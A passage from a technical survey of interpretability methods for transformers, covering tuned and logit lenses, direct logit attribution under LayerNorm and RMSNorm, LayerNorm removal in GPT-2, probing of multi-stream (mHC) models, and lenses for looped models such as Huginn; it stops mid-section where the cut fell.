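The tuned lens is the right tool for measuring how well a linear map can predict the final output from a given layer. It is less suitable for finding out what the model would have answered if it had stopped at that layer, or whether its prediction changed in later layers. Sandmann and colleagues make the strongest version of this objection. They want to study disagreements with the final output, and training the lens penalises every one of them.

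When a layer contains no usable information, the tuned lens can't do better than a fixed guess. The fixed guess that minimises its training objective, the average KL divergence, is the average of the model's final outputs. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 in half the texts and 0.3 in the other half, the best fixed guess for A is 0.6. In a language model, this average favours the most common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, so a translator at an uninformative layer will predict those.

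### "Guess-then-refine"

This default makes the main finding of Gupta and colleagues hard to interpret. They used the tuned lens to follow predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, cutting Wikipedia passages off at random points and recording the top token at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common in over 75% of cases, compared with about a third in the final output. By the last layer, about 80% of those early predictions had changed. When the first layer's top token was outside the 1,000 most common, it changed nearly every time.

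Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first guess from word frequency and then refine the guess as context comes in. But the tuned lens would show the same pattern if the early layers made no guess at all and merely held little that a linear map could use. They offer three replies:

- If the training objective caused the pattern, they argue, it would show at every layer, because every translator has the same objective. This doesn't follow, since a translator falls back on common tokens only where the layer offers nothing better.
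- In Pythia-6.9B, the average probability of each token under the tuned lens matches the average final probability. A lens that ignored the text and always returned the average output would pass this test perfectly.
- They trained new translators with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" still came first in a large share of early-layer predictions. This is the best of the three tests, because the lens then had little incentive to learn that word. But the other common words kept their full weight, and if their rows in U resemble that of "the", a map that favours them may favour it as well.

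The same problem affects Gupta and colleagues' results for different kinds of words. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that token first ranked top around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Gupta and colleagues infer that easy words need less computation. However, a lens that always returned "the" would match the final prediction from the first layer whenever that prediction was "the", so some of the gap would appear even without early computation. They also measured how often each layer's top token matches the final one and call this an early-exit experiment, but they decoded those layers with the same tuned lens.

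Gupta and colleagues' evidence on multiple-choice questions is stronger, because part of it doesn't involve a lens. In the tuned lens's readings, the permitted answers (A to D, or "positive" and "negative") move to the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the choice between them comes later. To test this, they took the stream vector from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after early insertions, but answered "positive" or "negative" after late ones. In three of the four models, this switch came at about the layer where the lens had shown the permitted answers reaching the top ranks. In Llama 3 8B, the lens showed them getting there too late, because near-misses such as "neutral" and lowercase letters were also in the top ranks.

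When Pythia-6.9B answered factual questions with one token, the right token first reached the top ranks after about 15 layers. In three-token answers, the first token took about 27 layers, the second 20 and the third 12. The later tokens probably took fewer layers because the earlier ones were already in the text, just as "York" is easier to predict after "New". It is harder to explain why the first token of a multi-token answer took more layers than a one-token answer. This pattern may not be general, because among wrong answers, multi-token answers did not take more layers than one-token answers.

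### A lens for post-norm models

The equivalence between the logit lens and silencing the later sublayers fails in a true post-norm model, where x′ = Norm(x + F(x)). If F contributes nothing, the norm still acts on x. With RMSNorm and K norms left to go, the vector that arrives at the top is

g₁ ⊙ g₂ ⊙ … ⊙ g_K ⊙ x, rescaled to standard size

so the gains of all the remaining norms multiply. If 30 norms remain and each has a gain of 1.05 on one coordinate and 1 elsewhere, that coordinate grows by a factor of 4.3 relative to the others. Applying only the last norm to x would miss nearly all of this. OLMo 2 and Gemma don't have this problem. Their output norms act before the addition, so silencing the sublayers leaves the stream as it is, and the ordinary lens works.

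Sandmann and colleagues built a post-norm lens for Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network has 15 blocks, a width of 768 and one token for each of the 64 squares. Instead of an unembedding, it has a policy head that turns the final vectors into probabilities for the legal moves. To decode block k, they do the following:

1. Run the network normally up to the end of block k.
2. In all later blocks, set the attention and MLP outputs to zero but keep every LayerNorm and its gain.
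3. Recompute each norm's mean and standard deviation from the vector that now reaches it.
4. Set the biases of these later norms to zero, since they too are contributions from later blocks.
5. Apply the policy head unchanged.

The network also multiplies the stream by about 2.34 before each addition. They keep this factor, though the following norm cancels it once the outputs are zero. Dropping the biases is the most debatable step, because a bias might align one block's vectors with the next block's. They tested the method with and without the biases, and the share of chess puzzles solved differed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

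Matches between the layers tested whether the decoded moves were meaningful. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 993 after block 5 (counting from 0), then only to 1,082 after block 10, and reached 2,268 at the output. A lens that decoded noise wouldn't produce this rise, although restricting the head to legal moves helps every layer a little.

For some puzzles, the lens also showed the right move at an intermediate layer although the final output was wrong. With 15 earlier readings per puzzle, some of these successes must be luck. But 63.4% of these puzzles were still solved after the last attention sublayer, so the last MLP caused most of the reversals. One subset contained puzzles where the right move ranked first just before the last block and other tests had shown look-ahead in the network. In 29.9% of that subset, cutting a single attention weight that carries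 information about a future move removed the right move from first place. A tuned lens would have tended to hide puzzles that were solved early and then lost, because it is trained to agree with the final output.

The method needs no training, so it should also work on post-norm language models, though the results may be less complete. Leela's policy head uses all 64 squares, while a language model predicts from a single token's vector. A lens applied to that vector misses whatever later attention layers would bring in from other tokens.

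### Directions for words a model could say

Both lenses read an intermediate state as a prediction of the next token. A model may also represent a word that it will use a sentence later, or only if asked. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for such representations with the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures each activation's causal effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

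A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. For a stream vector h and the final vector xₙ at the same token, it records how much each coordinate of xₙ would change after a small change in each coordinate of h. In a pre-norm model, the update rule gives

∂xₙ/∂h = I + the derivatives of all later sublayer outputs with respect to h

where I is the identity matrix. The logit lens in effect keeps I and drops the rest. A simple Jacobian lens would average the whole matrix over many texts and multiply it by U, which gives every vocabulary word its own direction at each layer. Including the effect of h on later tokens extends this to words that the model might say further on.

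The tuned lens also compensates for the missing blocks, but it does so by fitting predictions. Suppose two coordinates of h always have the same value in the training texts, and later blocks use only one of them. A tuned lens can base its prediction on either. A Jacobian lens is closer to an intervention than to a probe in this respect. For the unused coordinate, it counts only the direct contribution to the final vector, because the later blocks' part of the derivative with respect to that coordinate is zero and only the identity term remains.

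Averaging can hide a coordinate's effect. If raising the coordinate makes a word more likely in half the contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the model uses the coordinate every time. Derivatives also describe only small changes, and a large change can produce very different attention weights.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations they find the J-space and compare it to the brain's "global workspace", an idea from a theory about which mental contents a person can report. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), one can describe, control and use such contents for deliberate reasoning. In a commentary on the study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the finding in a band of intermediate layers. If this holds up, the method would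 reveal words there that the logit lens might miss, because the lens decodes best near the top layers. Claude's weights aren't public, so other researchers have to test the method on other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model and concludes that the study neither demonstrates nor rules out subjective experience in Claude.

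## Dividing a prediction among the model's components

A lens decodes the whole stream vector at some layer, whereas direct logit attribution decodes the output of one component at a time. A component can be the embedding, a sublayer, an attention head or a single neuron. In a pre-norm model, the last stream vector is the sum of the components' outputs. If the final norm were linear, the logit would also be a sum, with one contribution from each component. But the norm divides by the RMS or standard deviation of the whole sum, which depends on every component.

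### A fixed scale and an exact effect

The usual approximation treats the divisor as a constant. Let r be the last stream vector, S its RMS, g the final gain and c one component's output. The component's attribution for token v is

DLA(c) = Σ Uᵥᵢ gᵢ cᵢ / S

S keeps the value it had when the model processed the text, so the attributions of all components add up to the logit. For LayerNorm, S is the standard deviation, c must be centred first, and the bias is a separate term. The approximation is still standard, and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses it.

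The exact direct effect comes from removing the component and normalising again:

DE(c) = Uᵥ · Norm(r) − Uᵥ · Norm(r − c)

The effect is "direct" because all other components keep their outputs, even later ones that would have responded to the change.

A component's attribution can be zero when its direct effect is not. In a stream with two coordinates, for example, one component might write (0, 4) while everything else adds up to (3, 0). If all gains are 1 and the token's row of U is (1, 0), the token's logit is the first coordinate after normalisation. The full vector (3, 4) has an RMS of 3.54, which gives a logit of 3 / 3.54 = 0.85. The component writes nothing to the first coordinate, so its attribution is 0. Without it, the vector is (3, 0), the RMS falls to 2.12 and the logit rises to 1.41, so the component's direct effect is −0.57. If the only other token has a logit of 0, removing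 the component raises the first token's probability from 0.70 to 0.80.

One might try to improve the approximation by using the norm's full derivative, which includes the change in scale. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from this derivative, but then replaces it with the identity matrix to get a simpler score. In our example, the full derivative comes close to the exact effect but no longer divides up the logit:

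| Method | Rest of the stream, (3, 0) | Component, (0, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Exact direct effect | 0.85 | −0.57 | 0.28 |
| Full derivative | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |

The last row sums to zero for any vector, because scaling up the whole stream doesn't change the norm's output. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove the underlying identity in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. The shares add up to the logit only if the scale is held fixed, which means ignoring each component's influence on the scale.

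The earlier four-coordinate model shows how much this can matter. For token A, the embedding, attention and MLP have attributions of 0.8, 0 and 1.6, but exact direct effects of −0.01, −0.16 and 1.07. The embedding points towards A, but it also lengthens the stream enough to cancel its contribution.

### When the error is large

With S′ for the scale after removing the component, and leaving out any bias terms, the error is

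DLA(c) − DE(c) = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit − DLA(c))

In the two-coordinate example, this is (3.54/2.12 − 1) · 0.85 = 0.57. The change in scale multiplies the rest of the logit, so even a small change can produce an error larger than a small attribution. Suppose a head's output is a tenth as long as the stream and perpendicular to everything else in it. Removing it changes the scale by only 0.5%. If the logit is 10 and the head's attribution is 0.15, the error is 0.05, half the exact effect of 0.10.

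Centring the unembedding, or attributing the difference between two tokens' logits, keeps any constant shared by all tokens from inflating the error.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an equivalent formula that also covers replacing a head's output. Rushing and Nanda call the fixed-scale attribution the "direct effect", so their figures aren't exact effects in the sense used here. They tested a head in the last block of Pythia-160M. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in this model, so only the final norm comes after that head. On the 2% of tokens where the head's attribution was highest, the norm's scale fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from another text, in 99% when they used its average output, and in all cases when they used zeros.

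For another head in that block, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's attribution was positive. By the formula, this happens when rescaling the logit adds more than removing the head's contribution subtracts. For example, if the logit is 15, the attribution is 0.2 and S/S′ is 1.02, rescaling adds 0.02 · 15 = 0.30 and removing the contribution subtracts 0.2 · 1.02 ≈ 0.20, so the logit rises by about 0.10.

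Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models and over many layers, the final norm compensates for around 30% of a head's attribution on average, a figure they describe as directional. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which raises the average if the true values are often negative. For example, −50% and 50% average to 0%, but the limit changes −50% to 0%, so the average becomes 25%.

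Attribution can still identify the important components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) measured components in a circuit for comparing numbers in two ways, by multiplying their outputs by the unembedding and by replacing their direct contributions. The results were "largely similar", and for the sums over the most important neurons they differed only in magnitude. These components strongly affected the task, so a change in scale may matter less for them.

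### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Fine-tuning can also make the final norm linear. Heimersheim showed in 2024 that GPT-2 Small can work without LayerNorm, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four GPT-2 sizes. They replaced each norm's standard deviation with a fixed number:

FakeLN(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / s_avg + b

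Here s_avg is the average standard deviation over many tokens. The result is a linear map plus a constant, which weight folding can absorb into the next layer.

Replacing all the norms at once damages the model beyond repair, so they replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They treated the norm before attention as two norms, one for the queries and keys and one for the values. The order for GPT-2 Small was:

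1. From step 20, replace the norms before the MLPs, one every two steps from the bottom block up.
2. From step 44, do the same for the queries and keys.
3. From step 68, replace the value norms, one every three steps.
4. At step 104, replace the final norm, then continue training to step 300.

They recalculated each average during training and froze it when they replaced the norm. An extra loss penalised differences between tokens' standard deviations at the top of the stack. The 2024 procedure lacked this loss and didn't work on the larger models. Even with the extra loss, gradients sometimes exploded, most often while they were replacing the value norms.

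As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its norms in place. The table compares losses (lower is better) on OpenWebText, and shows how much removing the norms raised the loss on a filtered version of The Pile, a more varied collection of text.

| Model | Steps | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Cost | Cost on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
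| Small | 300 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 0.0671 | 0.0645 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 0.0252 | 0.0628 |
| Large | 600 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 0.0144 | 0.0085 |
| XL | 800 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 0.0253 | 0.0171 |

A loss increase of 0.0253 means that the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities falls by about 2.5%. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. The copies have a higher loss than the original models on the filtered Pile, partly because of the fine-tuning. For GPT-2 Large, the difference is 0.0812, of which 0.0727 also appears in the control.

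The models processed about half a million tokens at each step, so GPT-2 XL needed roughly 410 million in total. The amount of training needed for removal doesn't grow steadily with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, although the training settings for Large and XL needed a lot of tuning.

### The failures of GPT-2 XL

On the unfiltered Pile, the XL copy has an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians are close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three of the 10,000 test sequences cause almost all of the difference, so their loss averages roughly 400,000 per token. In one of them, a piece of code, the loss jumps from 11 to 600,000 between one token and the next and then stays in the thousands or higher.

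Baroni and colleagues traced the failures to tokens or combinations of tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText, such as a tab after a line break. They don't explain how these produce such extreme losses. Perhaps an unusual token produces a very long stream vector, which a real LayerNorm would shrink but a fixed scale would not. Attention could then spread the error to later tokens.

Removing the norms doesn't have to cause this. Kanavalau and colleagues gradually and simultaneously replaced all of GPT-2 XL's norms with fixed scales, and used an extra loss term to keep the last stream vector near a fixed size. The resulting model has a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile. Another version keeps the final norm and has a lower loss of 2.53, but it doesn't help with direct logit attribution, because only the final norm makes that method inexact.

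### From 49% error to none

Baroni and colleagues then compared attribution with the exact direct effect for every attention head of GPT-2 Small, using the correct token's logit on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute difference between the two by the average absolute direct effect:

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
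| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The two formulas are identical when the divisor is fixed, so the zero confirms that the code is right but isn't evidence about the original model. The 49% is the informative result, but it is an average over many heads and tokens, so individual attributions may be off by more or less than half. It also doesn't measure how often attribution ranks the heads in the wrong order.

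They expected attribution patching to improve as well. Activation patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt needs a separate run for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ gradient at the corrupted activation · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

LayerNorm seemed a likely source of error because its gradient is zero in the direction of the stream vector. In the two-coordinate example, adding (−6, −8) to (3, 4) reverses the vector and changes the logit from 0.85 to −0.85, but the gradient predicts no change.

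To test this, they patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts that require the model to choose the right name. The estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). The remaining error probably comes from the softmax in attention and the non-linear functions in the MLPs, which the gradient also treats as linear.

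### Is the copy a fair stand-in?

Attribution can be exact in a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, but it then describes the copy, and the fine-tuning changes some of the model's internal behaviour. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's stream vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early attention sublayer, while in the copy it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention is 55% in the original and 45% in the copy.

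The copy also loses one way of regulating confidence. GPT-2's last MLP contains "confidence neurons", which write long vectors in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Like the component (0, 4), these vectors lengthen the stream, so the final norm shrinks all the logits. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the top three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the entropy of the predictions fell by over 3%, while the loss changed by 0.1%. The same replacement had no effect in the copy.

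So the copy removes the attribution error partly by disabling components that fixed-scale attribution would miss. Its predictions are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, their average entropy falls from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from about 0.02 to 0.034. The disabled neurons don't account for all of this. Another possible cause, identified by Kanavalau and colleagues, is that without a final norm, training can reduce the loss on tokens the model already predicts correctly just by lengthening the last vector.

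These copies are themselves good models for studying how a language model can perform a task. A claim about the original model needs a further test on that model, such as removing the same head and measuring the exact effect. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a modified model of GPT-2 Small's size, which raised the loss by 0.0087. He then replaced some attention heads with simple programs and proved properties of a small circuit. He describes the result as "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model".

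### Larger models with RMSNorm

The 49% error may not hold for Llama or Qwen, because the size of the error depends on how much each component changes the scale, and that may be very different in a larger model. The error formula still applies to them, with the RMS as S, and Rushing and Nanda note that their mechanism works the same way with RMSNorm.

More components could make the error smaller. If a head's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, halving its length halves its attribution but cuts its effect on the scale to about a quarter. But if many outputs point in similar directions, the attribution and the effect on the scale both shrink by about half, so the relative error stays the same. Measurements are needed to tell how close a model is to each case.

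Once the heads' outputs are available, computing each exact effect takes one subtraction, one normalisation and one dot product, without running the model again. A researcher can use the fixed scale to divide up the logit and then check the exact effect of every component that matters to the conclusion.

The attribution is sometimes more useful than the exact effect. Sun and colleagues found that the last MLP of Llama 3 8B cancels massive activations. Suppose it removes a value of 1,000 from one of 4,096 coordinates, leaving every coordinate at 1 or −1, and the token's row of U has a 0 at that coordinate. The MLP's attribution is then 0. Without the MLP, the RMS would be 15.7 instead of 1, and the logit would lose 94% of its size. The exact effect correctly describes the result of removing the MLP, but it would be misleading to say that the MLP supplied 94% of the evidence for the token.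 Replacing the MLP's output with its average for first tokens keeps most of the cancellation and avoids this problem.

Neither number includes the responses of later components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, even if the norm is linear. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared attributions with full patching in DeepMind's Chinchilla, using the 45 components with the highest direct effects. The total effects followed the direct effects "only somewhat", and the top two components had much smaller total effects than direct effects. Later components and the norm can both contribute to this gap.

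There is also little evidence that RMSNorm can be removed from models of this size. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed it while training models with up to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories, the loss rose by 0.8% to 1.8%. They point out that they didn't test the large outliers found in modern language models, which a fixed scale would handle worst.

### Attribution under sandwich norm

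In Gemma 2 and 3, a head's output goes through another norm before it reaches the stream. The attention module adds up the outputs z₁, z₂ and so on of its heads to get a vector a, and the model then adds g′ ⊙ a / RMS(a) to the stream, where g′ is the output norm's gain. One head's contribution to the stream, with that scale fixed, is therefore

c = g′ ⊙ z / RMS(a)

This c goes into the attribution formula. RMS(a) is computed from the whole attention output, so normalising each head separately would be wrong. The same step is needed for OLMo 2 and for single neurons, whose outputs pass through the norm after the MLP. For a whole sublayer, copying the vector after its output norm is enough.

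Suppose the stream entering the last block is (1, 1), two heads write (3, 0) and (0, 4), the MLP adds nothing, and all gains are 1. The attention output (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), which makes the last stream vector (1.85, 2.13), with an RMS of 1.99. For the token that reads the first coordinate, the attributions are:

| Term | With the output norm | Without the output norm |
|---|---|---|
| Entering stream | 0.50 | 0.50 |
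| First head | 0.43 | 1.50 |
| Second head | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.93 | 2.00 |

The model's logit is 0.93. Leaving out the output norm makes the first head appear to contribute more than the whole logit.

Calculating a head's exact direct effect now requires recalculating two scales, those of the output norm and the final norm. Without the second head, the output norm turns (3, 0) into (1.41, 0), so the first head's contribution to the stream grows even though its output is unchanged. The last stream vector becomes (2.41, 1) and the logit rises to 1.31, so the second head's direct effect is −0.38. Recalculating only the final norm's scale would give −0.32.

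If the calculation omits an output norm, the attributions won't add up to the logit. In Gemma 2, this check needs to use the logit before the soft cap.

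## Models with several residual streams, repeated layers or non-attention layers

The methods described so far assume that each token has one stream vector, that this vector passes through each block once, and that attention moves information between tokens. At least one of these assumptions is false for several open-weight models. Researchers can still train linear probes on all of these models, but they have to choose which stream, pass or internal state to probe.

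### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, give each token n residual streams instead of one. The sublayers keep their ordinary width d. With X for the n × d matrix whose rows are the streams, one step is

X′ = B X + C · F(A X)

Here A holds n read weights, which combine the streams into a single input for the sublayer F (including its norm). C holds n write weights, which set how much of the output each stream receives. B is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams. The model usually computes these weights separately for each token, from learned constants and a part that depends on the token's streams. All streams start as copies of the embedding.

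For example, two streams might hold (4, 0) and (0, 2), with read weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The sublayer's input is then (3, 0.5). Its output might be (1, 1), with write weights of 1.5 and 0.5, while each stream keeps 90% of itself and takes 10% of the other. Mixing gives (3.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 1.8), and adding the weighted output gives (5.1, 1.7) and (0.9, 2.3).

The mixing matrices multiply together over many sublayers. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that the product of these matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. They proposed manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which require the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. The model approximates this by rescaling the columns and then the rows, 20 times. The largest amplification fell to a factor of about 1.6, and the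 final loss was 0.021 lower than with an ordinary residual stream.

According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both V4 models use mHC with four residual streams. V4-Flash has 43 blocks and a width of 4,096, and V4-Pro has 61 blocks and a width of 7,168.

### Three inputs for a probe

A probe on such a model can use all the streams joined into one long vector, their mean, or the mixture A X that the next sublayer receives.

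| Probe input | Numbers per token, V4-Flash | Numbers per token, V4-Pro | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All streams joined | 16,384 | 28,672 | four times as many weights to fit |
| Mean of the streams | 4,096 | 7,168 | loses the differences between streams |
| Mixture for the next sublayer | 4,096 | 7,168 | loses streams with low read weights |

V4-Flash has 87 stream sites, so storing the joined streams at all of them in 32-bit numbers takes 5.7 MB per token.

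A joined probe can learn to use the mean or any single stream, because each is a fixed linear function of the joined vector. It can't reproduce the mixture exactly, because the read weights change from token to token. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) also describes a static version that uses the same weights for every token, so a joined probe can learn that mixture too.

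Averaging the streams loses more when they are less similar. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.404 between pairs of streams in V4-Flash, from block 1 onwards. If all four streams had the same length and every pair had this similarity, the mean would keep 55% of their average squared length, and the other 45% would lie in the differences between them. The streams are still identical at the first sublayer, so checking that they match there is a quick test of the extraction code.

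The mixture is the right input for testing what information is available to a particular sublayer, but it is less suitable for a layer sweep. A property held in a stream with a low read weight would be hard to detect until a later sublayer gives that stream more weight, and the resulting rise in probe accuracy would look like new computation.

There seems to be no published comparison of probes on these three inputs. With enough labelled texts, the joined streams are the safest choice for testing whether a property is linearly readable at all. With few texts, it makes sense to choose between the mean and the mixture on validation data.

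### How trained models use their streams

A researcher could also probe only one stream, though whether this works depends on the model. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained small models with four streams and found that a single stream dominated. It supplied most of the sublayers' input and received most of their output, and its vectors grew much longer than those of the other streams in the deeper layers. They also trained crosscoders, which reconstruct all four streams from one shared set of sparse features. From block 4 onwards, most features belonged mainly to the dominant stream.

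In V4-Flash, the dominant stream changes with depth. Streams 0 and 1 have the largest read weights at 32 of the 44 sublayers in blocks 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 have the largest at 36 of the 42 sublayers in later blocks. A sweep of stream 0 alone would therefore follow a stream that most later sublayers hardly use.

Zhao and colleagues also estimate how many streams a sublayer effectively uses, with the formula

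1 / Σ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is stream j's average share of the weights. Shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.87, close to the median of 1.88 for the read weights. The weaker streams still matter, though. Keeping only the three largest read or write weights for each token raised perplexity by at most 2.7%, but keeping only two raised it by 12% to 14%.

The streams mix mostly in the lower half of the model. Replacing the mixing matrices in blocks 22 to 42 with the identity, which keeps the streams separate, raised perplexity by 1.9%. Doing the same in blocks 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. Stream 3 in block 25 is therefore still roughly the same stream in block 40, but stream numbers are less consistent across blocks in the lower half. The 41% increase measures how much the trained model depends on its early mixing, and a model trained without that mixing might show a much smaller increase. When Alimaskina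 and colleagues trained small models that mixed the streams only in every sixth layer, perplexity on held-out text from the training collection hardly changed.

Similar streams aren't necessarily interchangeable. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model, set two of its streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of the two and measured how much of the damage to the output probabilities this repaired. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one repaired 75% to 81% of the damage on average. For streams 1 and 3, which are also fairly similar, restoring stream 3 repaired 82%, but restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%. The model answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so these results may not hold for a capable model.

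The read, write and mixing weights in such a model depend on the streams, so any intervention on one stream can also change how the model combines all of them. Peng and colleagues kept the weights from the undisturbed run, which isolates the effect of the stream's content. Letting the model recompute the weights instead measures the total effect.

### Lenses and attribution with several streams

The constraint on mHC makes the logit lens easier to adapt. Because the columns of B sum to 1, mixing doesn't change the mean of the streams. With m for this mean and c̄ for the average write weight,

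m′ = m + c̄ · F(A X)

In the two-stream example, the average write weight is 1 and the output is (1, 1), so the mean of the streams goes from (2, 1) to (3, 2). The mean is therefore a running sum much like an ordinary residual stream, except that each output is multiplied by the average write weight, which varies between tokens.

The original hyper-connections sum the streams before the output, as Vemula notes. If an mHC model does the same and then applies RMSNorm, the logit lens on the mean gives the prediction the model would make if all later sublayers output zero. The sum is four times the mean, and RMSNorm removes this factor. Direct logit attribution also works if each sublayer's output is multiplied by the sum of its write weights.

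Both results are approximate in practice, because 20 rounds of rescaling don't make every column sum exactly 1. This causes the remaining amplification of up to 1.6 in the 27-billion-parameter model, so an early output can count for more in the final sum than its write weights suggest. Applying the model's actual mixing matrices removes the error. The right calculation also depends on how the model's code merges the streams. If it uses learned weights, the lens has to use them too. In Vemula's split-stream model, the lens should be applied to the answer stream.

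### Attention to a distant layer's output

In an ordinary transformer, each block computes its keys and values from the stream entering it. The released model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40 blocks, and global attention in the upper 20 instead takes its keys and values from the stream leaving the lower half. Each block still computes its own queries and attends to a sliding window of recent tokens in the usual way. Most prompt tokens can then skip most of the upper half's computation, so the model activates 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating.

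Attention outputs still go into the residual stream, but the design affects probing in three ways:

- In normal use, upper-half stream vectors are missing for most prompt tokens. A monitor at block 30 can't average over a long prompt unless the developer runs all the blocks on every token, which gives up the saving. A probe on the stream leaving the lower half avoids the problem.
- Changing a distant token's stream in the upper half can affect later tokens only through the sliding windows. If each window covers 128 tokens, as in V4-Flash, 20 blocks can carry the change about 2,500 tokens at most. Beyond that, activation patching will show no effect, whatever information the vector contains.
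- Some blocks reuse the global keys and values of an earlier block. Patching these changes several blocks at once.

The model also uses a version of mHC, so anyone probing it must again choose between the joined streams, their mean and a mixture of them. There seems to be no interpretability study of the model yet, and these three points are deduced from its published design.

Kimi K3 replaces the running sum with Block Attention Residuals, so the earlier test of x′ − x is worth running on that model before using any method that depends on the sum.

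### Models that repeat their layers

A looped or depth-recurrent model runs the same blocks several times, which gives it more computation per token without more parameters. The block, token and pass together identify a site in such a model.

Huginn-3.5B has two opening blocks, four recurrent blocks (R1 to R4) and two closing blocks (the coda). With 16 passes through the recurrent blocks, a token goes through 2 + 4 · 16 + 2 = 68 blocks, although only eight are distinct. A hook on R1 fires 16 times, and code that stores activations under the module's name may keep only those from the last pass. R1 also combines the opening blocks' output with the state from the previous pass. The first pass has no previous state, so it uses random noise instead. Two runs on the same text therefore give different activations unless the researcher fixes the random seed.

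Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, decoded Huginn's states in two ways. One was the logit lens. The other, the coda lens, first passes the state through the model's own closing blocks:

CodaLens(s) = U · Norm(Coda(Norm(s)))

One test used 100 arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) · 2 and counted how many of the top five tokens could begin a number. The logit lens often returned such tokens after R1, R2 and R3 but almost never after R4. For one state after R4, the logit lens gave "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. Nearly all of the coda lens's top tokens could begin a number after R4, but virtually none could after R1 and R2.

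The likely explanation is that R4 is the only recurrent block whose output the coda receives in normal use, so the coda wasn't trained on the other blocks' outputs. After R4 on the fifth pass, the coda lens gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped after five passes, but its output after R1 can't be interpreted this way. The logit lens skips the coda, so the odd words it produces after R4 aren't evidence that the numbers are missing there. A sweep over all 68 blocks with either lens produces a zigzag that depends as much on the choice of lens as on the model's progress.

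Lu and colleagues also looked for step-by-step reasoning inside the loop. For 2 · 3 + 1, a model working in steps should favour the intermediate result, 6, before the final answer, 7. They tracked the intermediate and final tokens across the passes on 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, using R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens. Both tokens rose quickly in the early passes, without the expected delay for the final answer. In most examples, the two tokens swapped order around the sixth pass, which Lu and colleagues do not explain. The result is weak evidence against hidden reasoning, because Huginn answers only 19% of such questions correctly and might represent intermediate results in a form that neither lens decodes.

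*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, September 2026) found much clearer intermediate results in two small looped models, each with three shared blocks and a width of 256. Given a starting entity and a list of relations, the model has to follow the relations one by one to a final entity. Training covered at most 11 steps and gave feedback only on the final answer.

The logit lens found the intermediate entities in different places:
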